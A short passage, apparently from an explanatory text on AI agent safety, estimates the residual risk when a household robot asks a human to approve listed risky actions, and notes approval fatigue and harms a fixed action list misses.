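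For the listed actions, the remaining harm comes from the helper's mistakes. If 1% of tasks could cause a fire and the helper wrongly approves 1% of those, the robot starts a fire once in 10,000 tasks, or about every 500 days at 20 requests a day. The helper's error rate could be higher if the owner has approved fifty harmless microwave requests and no longer reads the question. The owner is more likely to notice the danger if the question mentions the metal bowl than if the robot only asks "Shall I start the microwave?", but the robot can mention the metal only if it has detected it.

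A list of actions also misses harm that comes from doing nothing, such as leaving a pan on a lit stove, and harm from a series of steps that are each harmless. If one unlisted failure could cause a loss of 1,000, then B is still 1,000 and the smaller calibration set is no longer enough. Plaut and colleagues' rule of asking in unfamiliar situations could catch some unlisted hazards, but the agent would also ask many questions about things that are new but safe.
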